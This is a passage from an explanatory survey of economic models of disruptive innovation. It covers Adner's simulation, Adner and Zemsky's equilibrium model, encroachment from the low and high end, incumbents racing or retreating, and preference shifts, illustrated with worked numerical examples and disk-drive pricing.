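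The firms in Adner's model have no managers, investors or inherited cost structure, yet a firm whose market is invaded still moves upmarket, so the organisational causes are not necessary for the retreat, though they may well speed it up. Konno cites an analysis of the disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998, which found that established firms held back from investing mainly because they feared losing sales of existing products. Adner's model does not include this fear. Both accounts also require the firm to have a more demanding market to retreat to. Konno notes that a firm with no higher tier above it would have little choice but to fight, and in Adner's model a firm whose customers all had low thresholds would gain little by improving its product.

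### How much depends on the angle rule

The asymmetry of 86 against 56 percent depends on where Adner draws the trajectories. His rule makes the angle proportional to the weight, but the best direction under the segment's formula is slightly different. For products at a fixed distance from the origin, performance is highest when *x* and *y* are in the ratio √*γ* to √(1 − *γ*). With a *γ* of 0.9, that is an angle of about 18 degrees, compared with 9 under Adner's rule.

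At a distance of 10, the specialised product then has 9.49 of the first attribute and 3.16 of the second. Its performance for its own segment rises from 8.21 to 8.50, so Adner's angle makes the product more specialised than its customers would like. Its performance for the balanced segment rises far more, from 3.93 to 5.48. The balanced product does not move.

| | Adner's angle rule | Direction that maximises performance |
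|---|---|---|
| What A gets from B's product, relative to its own | 86% | 83% |
| What B gets from A's product, relative to its own | 56% | 77% |

The balanced technology's advantage shrinks from 30 percentage points to under 6. Suppose the least demanding niche buyer needs a performance of 10. The balanced product reaches that level at a distance of 14.1. The specialised product reaches it at 25.4 under Adner's rule, but at 18.3 if it follows the better direction. The stretch in which only one firm can invade is then a little over a third as long, and the incumbent might be selling in the niche well before it has lost its own market. The result could look more like convergence than disruption, but only a new run of the simulation could settle that.

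The asymmetry returns if the mainstream segment puts more weight on its preferred attribute. With a *γ* of 0.99 instead of 0.9, and trajectories in the direction that maximises performance, the mainstream segment gets 73 percent from the balanced product and the balanced segment gets 45 percent from the specialised one. Adner's general point holds, but his weights of 0.9 and 0.5 support it less than they appear to.

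The comparison also treats products at the same distance from the origin as equally advanced. Under Adner's rule, the two attributes of the balanced product add up to 14.1 and those of the specialised product to 11.4. If equally advanced products must instead have equal sums, the specialised product moves 24 percent further from the origin. Segment A then gets 70 percent from the balanced product and segment B gets 69 percent from the specialised one, so the asymmetry almost disappears.

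Which way of measuring progress is correct depends on whether engineers find it easier to improve two attributes together or to push one of them further. A firm therefore can't judge how exposed it is from preferences alone. A specialised technology can make up for lopsided preferences if it improves quickly enough, while one that improves slowly is more vulnerable than Adner's measures suggest.

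### Limits of the model

Adner's firms look only one period ahead. An incumbent that could foresee period 23 might cut its price in advance or start work on a product for the niche. A far-sighted invader might also enter earlier, so it's unclear which firm would gain more from foresight. *Disruptive Timing* treats both entry and response as strategic decisions and lets the incumbent switch to the entrant's technology.

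Letting the incumbent adopt the new technology can change the outcome. Buchta, Meyer, Pfister and colleagues (2003), in *Technological Efficiency and Organizational Inertia*, simulated a former monopolist that may either keep its old technology or adopt the newcomer's. Their firms are also short-sighted. The newcomer took the lead only when the new technology was not too efficient and organisations were slow to change, "irrespective of details regarding the demand side". Their model explains which firm ends up ahead, while Adner's explains which technology does, so the two results need not conflict. An incumbent that adopts the new technology in time survives even though the old technology loses its market. Demand may therefore decide which technology wins, and inertia which firm does.

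The model also has no switching costs. In the price example, the buyer who needs a performance of 5 prefers the invader's product at 3.60. If changing suppliers cost this buyer another 0.70, for instance to redesign a computer around a different drive, the total would be 4.30, and the buyer would stay with the incumbent. Since the invader wins its first customers by narrow margins, even moderate switching costs could delay disruption for a long time.

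Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, can prevent disruption. *Investigating the Influence of Network Effects on the Mechanism of Disruptive Innovation* (2022) describes a simulation with 250 mainstream buyers and 75 niche buyers. All three of Adner's outcomes appeared when network effects were weak, but when the effects were strong, the mainstream firm took both segments regardless of the buyers' preferences.

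The disruption in that simulation is less surprising than Adner's because it occurred when most mainstream buyers (140 of 250) already put more weight on the newcomer's strong attribute. With 50 such buyers, the two firms shared the market. The experiment provides useful evidence about network effects but little about how a technology can win buyers who don't care about its special attribute.

Adner gives his two segments equal size, although niches are usually much smaller than the markets they threaten. A small niche could make an invasion more likely. The invader has to lower its price to enter the mainstream, and if it charges everyone the same price, it loses less income from its niche customers when there are few of them. But a small niche may not bring in enough money to pay for the years of improvement before the first mainstream sale. The network-effects simulation had unequal segments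 and still produced all three outcomes, which suggests that equal size isn't essential.

Adner used simulations to find the boundaries between isolation, convergence and disruption. The simulations show which outcome follows from particular weights, given the chosen thresholds, costs and sizes of improvement, but they don't provide a formula for how much asymmetry disruption requires, or for how that amount changes when one technology improves faster. In *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition*, Adner and Zemsky (2005) replaced the simulations with a model they could solve algebraically, in which the rates of improvement, segment sizes and number of firms can all vary.

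## When firms set prices strategically

The firms in Adner's simulation look one period ahead and take their rival's behaviour as given. Adner and Zemsky replace them with firms in equilibrium, meaning that each firm makes its best choice given what the others choose. Buyers' preferences alone then no longer determine the outcome. Two markets with identical buyers can end up differently because one has more competitors, or because firms in one can charge different customers different prices.

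The buyers in this model fall into separate segments, and the products differ vertically and horizontally. A new technology starts in an isolated niche. As it matures, it may expand and displace the established technology from the mainstream. Several firms can use each technology. As in Cournot's 1838 model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers take everything on offer, so firms set prices indirectly. To reach buyers who will pay less, a firm has to sell more, which lowers the price its existing customers pay.

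Adner and Zemsky show that the threat of disruption depends on how fast the technologies advance, how many firms use each one, the relative sizes of the segments, and whether firms can charge the segments different prices. Their 2003 working paper also lists marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Simple arithmetic shows whether each factor raises or lowers the threat.

### What it costs to leave the niche

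Suppose, in an example not taken from Adner and Zemsky, that one firm sells a new product that costs nothing to make. A niche of 100 buyers would pay up to 10 each, and a mainstream segment of 400 buyers would pay up to *p* each. If the firm has to charge everyone the same price, it earns 1,000 by staying in the niche and 500 × *p* by serving both segments, so it invades the mainstream only if *p* exceeds 2. If *p* is between 0 and 2, mainstream buyers would pay for the product, but the firm earns more by selling only to the niche.

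If the firm can charge each segment its own price, it keeps the 1,000 from the niche and adds 400 × *p*, so invasion pays at any positive *p*. This practice, called price discrimination, is easier for a drive maker that negotiates separately with each computer maker than for a shop that posts one price for everyone. It fails if mainstream buyers can resell to the niche, though a firm can sometimes avoid this problem by selling the mainstream a version that lacks what the niche values.

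With *N* niche buyers who pay *v*, *M* mainstream buyers and a marginal cost of *c*, invasion at a single price pays when

(*N* + *M*)(*p* − *c*) > *N*(*v* − *c*), or *p* > *c* + (*v* − *c*) × *N*/(*N* + *M*).

A higher marginal cost makes invasion harder. At a cost of 1 per unit, *p* has to exceed 2.80 instead of 2, and at a cost of 3 it has to exceed 4.40. Even a firm that can charge separate prices needs *p* to exceed cost. Disk drives cost at least about $120 to make, so they could never have invaded a market where buyers would pay only $100 for a drive.

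A small niche makes invasion easier, because the firm gives up less when it lowers its price. So does having more firms in the niche. If *n* firms share the 100 niche buyers equally, each earns 1,000/*n*. One that floods the market on its own pushes the price down to *p*, but it sells to all 400 mainstream buyers as well as to its own share of the niche. It gains if

*p* × (100/*n* + 400) > 1,000/*n*.

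With three firms, this holds for any *p* above 0.77. The price in the niche falls for all three, but the firm that expands bears only a third of that loss and keeps all the new sales. The table gives the mainstream price above which isolation breaks down, for mainstream segments of different sizes:

| Firms in the niche | 100 mainstream buyers | 400 mainstream buyers | 900 mainstream buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
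| 1 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Five small firms competing to sell a new technology in a tiny niche would therefore be a greater threat to an incumbent than a monopolist selling it in a large niche, provided the small firms can afford to keep developing the product.

### What the mainstream will pay

So far *p* has been a given number, but it depends on what the established firms offer. The buyer from the earlier examples who needs a performance of 5 would pay up to 8.00 for the incumbent's product and 6.73 for the invader's. At a price of 5.00, the incumbent's product leaves this buyer with a gain of 3.00, so the invader can charge at most 3.73. If competition among established firms pushed their price down to 4.20, the invader's limit would drop to 2.93. Disruption therefore becomes less likely as more firms use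 the established technology, and more likely as more firms use the new one.

Price discrimination also protects the incumbent. In the earlier example, cutting the price to win back buyers with low needs was costly because every customer got the lower price. If the incumbent could offer a price just under 4.28 only to buyers who were about to leave, it would still profit from them, since its unit cost is 4.00, and it could keep charging the rest 5.00.

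Technological advance raises *p* if mainstream buyers gain more from progress in the new technology than from progress in the old one. This can happen even if the new technology doesn't improve faster. Suppose the same buyer would pay up to 4.00 for a new product with a performance of 5 and up to 6.73 for an established one with a performance of 12. If both products improve by 8 units, these figures rise to 6.93 and 8.00. With the established price still at 5.00, the most the invader can charge rises from 2.27 to 3.93, because the established product's improvement falls on a flatter part of the curve.

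Two companion papers by the same researchers build this interaction between technical progress and buyers' valuation into models of business strategy. *Strategy Dynamics through a Demand-Based Lens* (Zemsky and Adner, 2003) uses it to work out which segments a new technology can enter. *A demand-based perspective on sustainable competitive advantage* (Adner and Zemsky, 2006) uses it to study how long a firm's advantage lasts.

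Progress can also keep a technology in its niche. Suppose that mainstream buyers would pay 1 today for the product in the first example, and 0.25 more each year. If the niche price stays at 10, a single firm that charges everyone the same price invades the mainstream after four years. If niche buyers' willingness to pay also grows, by 0.50 a year, the firm waits nearly seven years because it has more to lose by cutting its price. If their willingness to pay grows by 1.25 a year or more, the firm never invades, even though mainstream buyers value the product more every year.

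### Who gains from disruption

Adner and Zemsky find that a shift from isolation to disruption lowers prices and raises social welfare, the combined gains of buyers and firms. Profits for firms using the new technology may rise or fall.

Several competing firms might invade a market even though each ends up earning less, which a single firm wouldn't do. Suppose that three firms share the niche of 100 buyers and that the 400 mainstream buyers would pay 1. In isolation, when all three stay in the niche, each firm earns 333. Any one of them could earn 433 by invading the mainstream market while the others held back, so all three invade and share 500, or 167 each. They can't easily undo this, because one firm's retreat doesn't restore the old price.

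Niche buyers get the largest price cut, but they were already buying the product, so disruption moves money to them from sellers and leaves total welfare unchanged. The increase in welfare has to come from the mainstream market, where lower prices let more people buy or the new product is cheaper to make.

But the invading product is worse for mainstream buyers, and under slightly different assumptions this can outweigh the benefit of lower prices. Suppose all products cost nothing to make, and one established firm serves 12,000 mainstream buyers who value its product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 12. It charges 6 and sells 6,000 units. A second firm sells to a niche of 1,000 buyers who pay 2 each. Its product is worth 4 less than the established one to every mainstream buyer, and it must charge everyone the same price. The second firm earns more by invading the mainstream market, and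 the established price falls to 5.67. Buyers in both segments are better off, but the combined gains of buyers and firms fall from 56,000 to about 55,300 because some people now use a much worse product. Disruption is more likely to benefit society when the invading product is only a little worse or much cheaper to make.

### The incentive to innovate

Disruption also changes which improvements are profitable, an effect that Adner and Zemsky analyse alongside prices and welfare. In the example with one firm and one price, a firm in its niche earns 100 more if niche buyers become willing to pay 11 instead of 10. It earns nothing from a small improvement that only mainstream buyers value, unless the improvement takes *p* past 2. After the firm invades the mainstream, the incentives reverse. Niche buyers already pay far less than they would be willing to, so the firm earns nothing by raising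 their willingness to pay, while an improvement worth 1 to mainstream buyers lets it charge all 500 customers more. A technology that has just entered the mainstream is therefore likely to start improving in ways mainstream buyers value, and may stop improving for its original customers.

Competition can also take away the reward for adopting a better technology. *Adoption Time of a Maturing Disruptive Technology in a Duopoly Market* (Sun and Lin, 2021) models two firms at opposite ends of a line, with buyers spread evenly between them. A buyer's position represents taste, and a product is worth *K* less to the buyer for each unit of distance between them. The new technology has a lower *K* than the established one, so it suits a wider range of tastes, but at first it performs worse on the familiar attribute. One firm makes the established product more cheaply than its rival, but both have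 the same costs with the new technology.

A low *K* is good for buyers, but it makes the two firms' products closer substitutes. If the firms have equal costs, each charges its cost plus *K*, so halving *K* halves their margins. Suppose, for example, that *K* is 4 for the old technology and 2 for the new one, and that the leading firm has a cost advantage of 3 per unit only in the old technology. With the old technology, the leader earns 3.13 per buyer in the market and its rival earns 1.13. Once both have adopted the new technology, each earns 1.00, so the leader loses about two-thirds of its profit while the rival loses little.

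Sun and Lin conclude that technology competition typically cancels the extra profit from a new technology, and that firms with an advantage in the old market may therefore adopt late. In this model, a leader that delays is maximising its profit, though the delay may look like complacency.

### Mergers that move the boundary

In standard Cournot theory, a merger that brings no cost savings lowers welfare, and it profits the merging firms only if the industry is already highly concentrated. Suppose three identical firms with no costs face buyers whose valuations run evenly from 0 to 12. Each firm earns 9. If two merge, they earn 16 together instead of 18, because the third firm raises its output when they cut theirs. Adner and Zemsky show that neither conclusion has to hold if a merger can change which technologies compete.

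A merger could be profitable in a less concentrated industry, such as the one where three niche firms ended up with 167 each. If two of them merge, only two firms are left, and with a mainstream price of 1 neither has a reason to leave the niche on its own. If both return to the niche, the price goes back to 10 and each earns 500, whereas the merging pair earned 333 together before. The merger is profitable because it can end the invasion, which leaves mainstream buyers without a cheap alternative. The firms may not return, however, because the low price is also stable if both keep flooding the market.

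A merger of established firms can have the opposite effect. The figures below are again illustrative and do not come from Adner and Zemsky. Suppose that 13,000 mainstream buyers value the established product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 13. Two firms make it at a cost of 1 per unit. Two other firms make a new product at no cost and sell it to a niche of 1,000 buyers, who pay 12 each and have no use for the established product. Each mainstream buyer values the new product at 1 less than the established one, and the new product's makers must charge everyone the same price.

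Before the two established firms merge, each niche firm earns 6,000. If one of them invaded alone, it would earn only about 5,100, so both stay where they are. After the merger, the established firms would raise their price from 5 to 7 if nothing else changed. A niche firm could then earn about 10,600 by invading, so isolation breaks down.

| | Before the merger | After the merger, without invasion | After the merger, with invasion |
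|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the established product | 5.00 | 7.00 | 4.25 |
| Price of the new product | 12.00 | 12.00 | 3.25 |
| Mainstream buyers served | 8,000 | 6,000 | 8,750 |
| Joint profit of the established firms | 32,000 | 36,000 | 10,600 |
| Combined gains of all buyers and firms | 76,000 | 66,000 | 78,700 |

A merger that leaves a single maker of the established product thus lowers every price and raises welfare. But the merging firms would lose more than 21,000, even though managers who counted only their existing competitors would expect to gain 4,000.

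This result depends on how much niche buyers pay. If they paid 25 instead of 12, the niche firms would stay in their niche after the merger and mainstream buyers would pay 7. A regulator who accepted the prospect of disruption as a defence for a merger would therefore need a good estimate of what the niche firms would lose by invading. Even before the merger, the two niche firms would have earned about 6,800 each if both had invaded, but neither would have gained by invading alone. Markets with the same buyers, costs and firms can therefore be isolated or disrupted depending on what has happened before.

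Competition authorities usually begin a case by defining the relevant market, the set of products that compete with one another. In the example, sales records from before the merger would put the two products in separate markets, but the invasion would then show that the records were a poor guide. Adner and Zemsky offer their model as a contribution to the debate over market definition. Larouche and de Streel (2023), in *Disruptive Innovation and Antitrust*, go further and argue that in disruption firms compete over the market's boundaries themselves. They point to the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The Commission defined the markets so narrowly that it left Amazon almost entirely out of its analysis. Larouche and de Streel say Amazon's marketplace later overshadowed comparison shopping services, including Google's.

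Larouche and de Streel are particularly concerned about established firms that buy a potential disruptor to deny it a foothold, and they don't conclude that authorities should leave mergers alone. The first example shows why such a purchase could be attractive. Suppose that mainstream buyers would pay 3 for the new product, and that an established firm earns 5 from each of them. An independent niche firm that charges everyone the same price gains by entering the mainstream, since 500 × 3 is more than the 1,000 it earns in the niche. If the established firm owned the niche firm, the same move would cut its profit on each mainstream buyer from 5 to 3 and lower the niche price. It would earn 1,500 instead of 3,000, so it keeps the new product in the niche. Mainstream buyers then go without the product, even though it stays on sale.

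### What changes from the 2002 simulation

Adner and Zemsky's model follows the same course of events as Adner's simulation and also supports his emphasis on price. In his disruption run, the new product was good enough for some mainstream buyers long before any of them bought it. When firms set prices strategically, such a gap can also last because a firm whose niche customers pay well may not want to cut its price.

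The simulation had one firm for each technology, so it couldn't show that competition among niche firms encourages an invasion or that competition among incumbents discourages one. Preference overlap and asymmetry still affect how much mainstream customers will pay for a product designed for the niche. But a firm could measure both perfectly and still misjudge the threat if it ignored how many firms competed in the niche or how they set their prices.

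The two models also seem to disagree about prices. Adner's invaded firm moves upmarket and charges its remaining customers more, while Adner and Zemsky find that disruption lowers prices. Timing may explain most of the difference. Adner's simulation follows a firm that keeps improving its product for many periods after the invasion, whereas Adner and Zemsky's equilibrium result compares a market before and after the technologies start to compete. A price can fall when that competition starts and rise later as the product improves.

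*Disruptive Timing* credits Adner and Zemsky with formalising the conditions for whether disruption occurs, and adds the question of when. It accounts for what each firm learns by working with a technology, and for the fixed cost of entering the market. Even in the simplest example, this fixed cost can keep a firm out. With separate prices, mainstream customers who would pay 0.50 bring in 200, so a firm that had to spend 300 on new sales staff and distribution would not enter.

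Firms can also cooperate instead of competing for mainstream buyers. Digitopoly's *do disruptive technologies really overturn market leadership* (2013) outlines a theory by Joshua Gans, Matt Marx and David Hsu about technologies that are expensive for incumbents to try at first but improve quickly. The entrant competes for a while to prove its technology and then cooperates with the incumbents, who remain the market leaders. Mainstream buyers then adopt the new technology without the price war that produces most of the gains for buyers in the examples above.

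## Entry from the top, and old technologies that retreat

In the models so far, a new technology enters the mainstream by winning the buyers who need the least. Other researchers, working mostly between 2000 and 2012, found that some newcomers instead start with the customers who pay the most, and that some old technologies lose most of their market but keep a group of buyers who prefer them to the replacement. Mary Tripsas of Harvard Business School questioned the more basic assumption that buyers' preferences stay the same throughout.

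### Lines of willingness to pay

*The Impact of an Integrated Marketing and Manufacturing Innovation* (Schmidt and Porteus, 2000) compares two substitute products by what each customer would pay for them. If 100 customers stand in a row, ordered from the one who would pay most for the old product to the one who would pay least, a graph of willingness to pay against place in the row slopes downward. The new product's line, drawn for the same row of customers, may be higher or lower, and steeper or flatter. Each customer buys at most one product, and one may cost more to make than the other.

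For example, the customer in place *r* might value the old product at 100 − *r*, a newcomer with a flatter line at 60 − 0.5*r*, and a newcomer with a steeper line at 150 − 1.5*r*. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Schmidt and Porteus.

| Place in the row | Old product | Flatter newcomer | Steeper newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 55 | 135 |
| 30 | 70 | 45 | 105 |
| 50 | 50 | 35 | 75 |
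| 70 | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Customers compare what they would gain from each product after paying for it. If *H* is the height of a line at the front of the row, *s* its drop per place and *P* the price, the new product's advantage for customer *r* is

(*H*new − *P*new) − (*H*old − *P*old) + (*s*old − *s*new) × *r*.

When the new line is flatter, the last term grows with *r*, so the new product takes the old one's customers from the back of the row forward. Schmidt and Porteus call this low-end encroachment. When the new line is steeper, the last term is negative and the new product takes the customers at the front first. This is high-end encroachment. A price cut, or an improvement worth the same to everyone, changes how many people switch but not which end they come from. If the lines were parallel, everyone would switch at once.

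### One case of each

The old product costs 20 per unit to make. While it has no rival, its maker earns the most by charging 60 and selling to the first 40 customers. A second firm then introduces either the flatter product, which costs 10 per unit to make, or the steeper one, which costs 40. Each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's price.

| | No rival | Flatter newcomer | Steeper newcomer |
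|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the old product | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Price of the new product | – | 20 | 60 |
| Places that buy the old product | 1–40 | 1–40 | 41–70 |
| Places that buy the new product | – | 41–80 | 1–40 |
| Profit of the old product's maker | 1,600 | 800 | 300 |
| Profit of the newcomer | – | 400 | 800 |

The steeper product takes all 40 of the established firm's customers at once, while the flatter product takes none of them and sells to 40 people who bought nothing before. The established firm has to cut its price by a third to keep its customers from switching to the flatter product, but a manager who watched only unit sales would see no change. Schmidt and Porteus suggest that low-end encroachment helps explain why established firms sometimes miss a threat, using disk drives as their example.

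Each newcomer can then gain more customers. If further development raises what everyone would pay for the flatter product by 10, its customers run from about place 35 to place 91. If the cost of the steeper product falls from 40 to 30, it sells to the first 48 places instead of the first 40.

Schmidt and Porteus also work out what a single firm would do with both products. In the low-end case, it would charge 60 for the old product and 35 for the new one, and earn 1,700. An established firm that expects no rival would therefore earn only 100 more than it would from the old product alone. If launching the new product first would keep a rival out, the firm gains 900, because it would otherwise earn 800. Its incentive to launch a cheap product therefore depends heavily on whether it expects someone else to launch one.

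Schmidt and Druehl (2005), in *Changes in product attributes and costs as drivers of new product diffusion*, extended this static picture into a model of sales over time. They describe a product by its depth, which is the highest willingness to pay minus the unit cost, and its breadth, which depends on the slope. The flatter newcomer above has a depth of 50 and the old product a depth of 80. In the Bass model, the standard account of how new products spread, sales grow as some people try the product on their own (innovation) and others copy them (imitation). In Schmidt and Druehl's model, customers switch because changes in depth and breadth have made the new product the better buy. For example, buyers became willing to pay more for the 5.25-inch disk drive as its capacity grew each year.

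Schmidt and Druehl fitted the model to data on disk drives and microprocessors. This is fairly weak support, because they could choose the rates of change that best matched past sales, whereas a forecast would need those rates in advance. *Case Article—Seagate–Quantum*, a teaching case on the same ideas, links the lines to conjoint analysis, a survey method that asks people to choose among combinations of attributes and infers what they would pay for each one. Seagate could in principle have surveyed its desktop customers this way in 1985, instead of asking them whether they wanted a smaller drive.

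### Which end is the low end?

Adner's 2002 simulation followed one route into the mainstream, but the formula behind it also allows entry from the top. For example, suppose two buyers would each pay 4 for a just-adequate product, but one needs a performance of 5 and the other needs 17. The established product has a performance of 20, while a new one has a performance of 30 and costs 1.50 more. The extra performance is worth 1.03 to the undemanding buyer and 2.08 to the demanding one, so only the demanding buyer switches.

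The two models fit together less well when a worse product enters. In the earlier price example, the buyer who left for the worse product would have paid more for the established one (8.00) than the buyer who stayed with it (7.11). The buyer who left is at the low end by requirements but at the high end by willingness to pay.

Schmidt and Druehl treat low willingness to pay and low demand for performance as the same thing. Their 2008 article, quoted in Mount's *The Mechanisms that Drive Disruptive Innovation* (2012), defines the low end as the customers with the lowest willingness to pay and explains that these people have "the lowest demand for the product's key performance attributes". The two often do go together. A bank, for example, probably needs more from a computer than a household does and can pay more for it. But a student who needs a fast computer may barely be able to afford one.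 Adner's model can represent this student because it sets requirements and budgets separately, while a model that ranks customers on a single scale cannot.

The straight lines in Schmidt and Porteus's model give a definite order in which customers switch, and they can be estimated from a survey. But they don't explain why the old product's lead comes to matter less to buyers. Adner's model explains this by diminishing marginal utility, so a forecaster could sensibly use it to predict how the lines will move and Schmidt and Porteus's to predict who will switch first.

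### Expensive products that spread from below

Adner concluded that a low unit price ultimately brings about disruption. Mobile phones don't fit this conclusion well, since they displaced landlines despite being expensive. Druehl and Schmidt (2008) explain how in *A Strategy for Opening a New Market*. Early mobile phones had poor reception but met a need for mobility that landlines did not, so they could sell at a high price in what Druehl and Schmidt call a detached market. A business customer might think a mobile phone was a poor replacement for the office line and still be one of the first to buy one. As reception improved, people began to cancel their landlines, starting with students and apartment dwellers, while businesses kept their office lines.

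Schmidt and Druehl distinguish this from two other kinds of low-end encroachment. In the first, the new product begins in a fringe market, where needs differ only slightly from those of the old product's low-end customers. Mount says the 5.25-inch drive encroached on the 8-inch drive this way. In the second, the new product starts taking the old product's low-end customers immediately. Anderson (2008), summarising Schmidt and Druehl's work, gives the example of discount retailers competing with department stores.

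Mount infers from mobile phones and digital cameras that a low price is not necessary for disruption, though it may speed it up. This is true of the list price, but people who cancelled a landline usually owned a mobile phone already. If a mobile costs 60 a month and a landline 25, a student who already pays the 60 for mobility decides only whether better sound at home is worth another 25. If it is worth 10, the student cancels the landline. An office that values it at 40 keeps both. Using the mobile at home costs the student nothing extra, so Adner's point about price still holds if price means only the additional cost. But the assumption in Schmidt and Porteus's model, and in Adner's examples, that a customer buys one product or the other has to be dropped.

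### Starting with the best customers

Under the definition of disruption used here, a new product that is better on the main attribute is not disruptive, even if it takes the whole market. Schmidt and Druehl likewise match high-end encroachment with Christensen's sustaining innovations, such as a Pentium IV processor replacing a Pentium III. Usage varies, however, and strategy+business calls Federal Express a "top-down" disruption. In the early 1970s the US Postal Service and UPS dominated package delivery, and both had overlooked businesses that needed to send documents to one another very quickly.

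MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Position Your Innovation in the Marketplace* contrasts two products that each offered something new. Nintendo launched the Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive controller, at $250. It had slower processing and simpler graphics than the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3, and dedicated players never saw it as a replacement for them. Tesla launched the Roadster, an electric sports car, at $109,000. Its acceleration and ride were close to those of a Porsche 911, so drivers could have electric propulsion without giving up performance. To tell the two approaches apart, a firm has to ask whether its product is better or worse than existing ones at the basic job, and how novel its new attributes are.

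In *High-end Encroachment Patterns of New Products*, van der Rhee, Schmidt and Van Orden (2012) describe four paths for a product that opens a new market at the high end. It may spread down the market slowly, spread down rapidly, die out as a fad, or stay in its niche on purpose. They use this framework to explain why Apple cut the price of the first iPhone by a third 68 days after its introduction. They also argued that Tesla had to use the income from expensive cars to lower its costs quickly enough to reach ordinary buyers, whose purchases would lower costs further.

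The disruption run in Adner's simulation also depends on falling costs, but the niche firm in it has to prepare to sell to customers who pay less per unit than its current ones. A high-end entrant has an easier start because its first customers pay the most, and that revenue can finance its expansion into the rest of the market. But the established firm is likely to respond sooner, because it is losing the customers it watches most closely.

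### Racing and retreating

*'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats* (Adner and Snow, 2010) argues that staying with the old technology can be a rational choice for an established firm, not a failure of management. Such a firm can race, which means improving the old technology to hold off the new one, or it can retreat. A retreating firm accepts that the new technology will take most of the market and repositions the old one for buyers who still prefer it, in the same market or a different one.

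One of Adner and Snow's cases is the one-way pager, a small radio receiver that alerts its owner to a message. Mobile phones replaced it for most people, but hospitals kept using it. According to Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, Adner and Snow said at a conference that this was because pagers' low-powered signals work better around complex medical equipment and interfere with it less. Klein also mentions two of their other examples, audiophiles who prefer vinyl records and calligraphers who prefer fountain pens. Needles for the best turntables sell for thousands of dollars, so an obsolete technology does not necessarily retreat to customers with little money.

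Before mobile phones, a pager company had little reason to treat a nurse and a travelling salesman as different kinds of customer. Adner and Snow argue that the new technology reveals such differences. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, 100 of them in hospitals, and each would pay at most 20 a month for a pager that costs 6 a month to provide. The company's sales records would show no difference between them. When mobile phones arrive, a phone is worth 15 a month more than its price to an ordinary user, but only 2 more to a hospital user. Ordinary users will now pay at most 5 for a pager, which is less than it costs to provide, while hospital users will pay up to 18.

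If the company retreats, it charges 18, keeps the hospitals and earns 1,200 a month, compared with 14,000 before. If it races with an improvement that makes the pager worth 4 more to everybody, it can charge 9, keep all 1,000 customers and earn 3,000 a month before paying for the improvement. Racing is therefore more profitable than retreating as long as the improvement costs less than 1,800 a month. But once phones become worth another 4 to ordinary users, those users will again pay only 5 for the pager, and the company will have to improve it again or retreat.

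Firms in Adner's 2002 model can compete only by improving the same product, even after a rival invades their market. The model does not predict that an old technology will survive among customers who want something else from it. If hospitals were added as a third segment, with a third attribute for how a device behaves near medical equipment, the model would probably predict isolation between hospitals and everyone else. But this requires knowing about the attribute in advance, and in Adner and Snow's account, firms often discover it only after most of their other customers have left.

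In *Bold Retreat*, Adner and Snow write that firms that race the new technology, by redoubling their efforts to upgrade the old one, succeed in many cases. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* also disputes the view that threatened firms cling rigidly to a doomed technology, arguing that they respond actively and innovatively. The evidence needs care, because an old technology can appear to improve just by losing the users it served badly. If pagers deliver 95 percent of messages in hospitals and 75 percent on the road, and the two groups of users are equally large, the average is 85 percent. When the travellers leave, the average rises to 95 percent even though the pager has not changed.

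How long an old technology lasts depends on more than demand. *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution* examines ten generations of the equipment that prints circuits on semiconductor chips. Some took over the market within a year, some after ten years, and some never did. Much of the variation came from how the old technology's ecosystem (the other products and suppliers it relies on) interacted with the new one's. There is no comparable evidence on how often retreat or racing succeeds. Pagers, vinyl and fountain pens all found lasting niches, but such cases can't show how many firms looked for one and went out of business.

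### When preferences themselves change

Tripsas (2008), in *Customer preference discontinuities*, asks why a mature industry re-enters a period of technological turbulence. She looks at industries where buyers start to want something different, unlike hospital staff, who wanted the same thing before and after mobile phones arrived. Her model adds preference trajectories to the usual technological ones. In it, preferences change gradually for a while, then abruptly, and the abrupt changes help trigger the adoption of new technology.

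She illustrates this with the history of typesetting machines, which prepare text for printing. *Customer preference discontinuities* describes how the industry moved to analog phototypesetters, which set type photographically, then to phototypesetters built around a cathode ray tube, and later to laser imagesetters. Tripsas attributes all three transitions to a break in what customers wanted.

In Adner's model, each segment's weights on the two attributes are fixed, so only progress or a price cut can move a buyer from one technology to the other. A small change in the weights can also move buyers. In his disruption case, mainstream buyers start with a weight of 0.9 on the first attribute and get more benefit from the established firm's specialised product than from a balanced one equally far from the origin. If the weight falls to 0.82, the two products are about equal. At 0.5, the specialised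 product gives buyers little more than half the benefit of the balanced one, and the firm has lost its lead although neither product has changed.

The two accounts are easy to combine in theory, since a simulation can change the weights partway through. But Adner's model then no longer predicts when disruption will occur unless somebody can forecast the change in preferences. Tripsas's evidence also comes from the history of one industry, and it is hard to tell from history whether customers already wanted something new or learned to want it from the machines that offered it.

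In Adner's explanation, desktop makers eventually bought 3.5-inch drives without any change in their preferences. A follower of Tripsas could answer that they had come to want smaller machines. Purchases alone can't show which explanation is right, but a conjoint survey repeated every year with the same hypothetical drives at the same prices could have. If their preferences never changed, desktop makers would have given the same answers in 1989 as in 1985.

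## Testing the models against real markets

Adner supported his explanation with disk-drive prices from 1984 to 1990. In each of those years the 3.5-inch drive cost less per unit than the 5.25-inch drive but more per megabyte. A desktop maker for whom the smaller drive had enough capacity could therefore save money by choosing it, even if it didn't care about size. Christensen, describing the same purchases, thought desktop makers were paying extra to get a smaller drive.

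### What the prices can decide

Adner's explanation would have failed this test if the 3.5-inch drive had also been more expensive per unit, because only buyers who wanted a small drive would then have had a reason to buy it. But the low unit price is also consistent with Christensen's explanation, since buyers who wanted a smaller drive would also have been glad to pay less for it.

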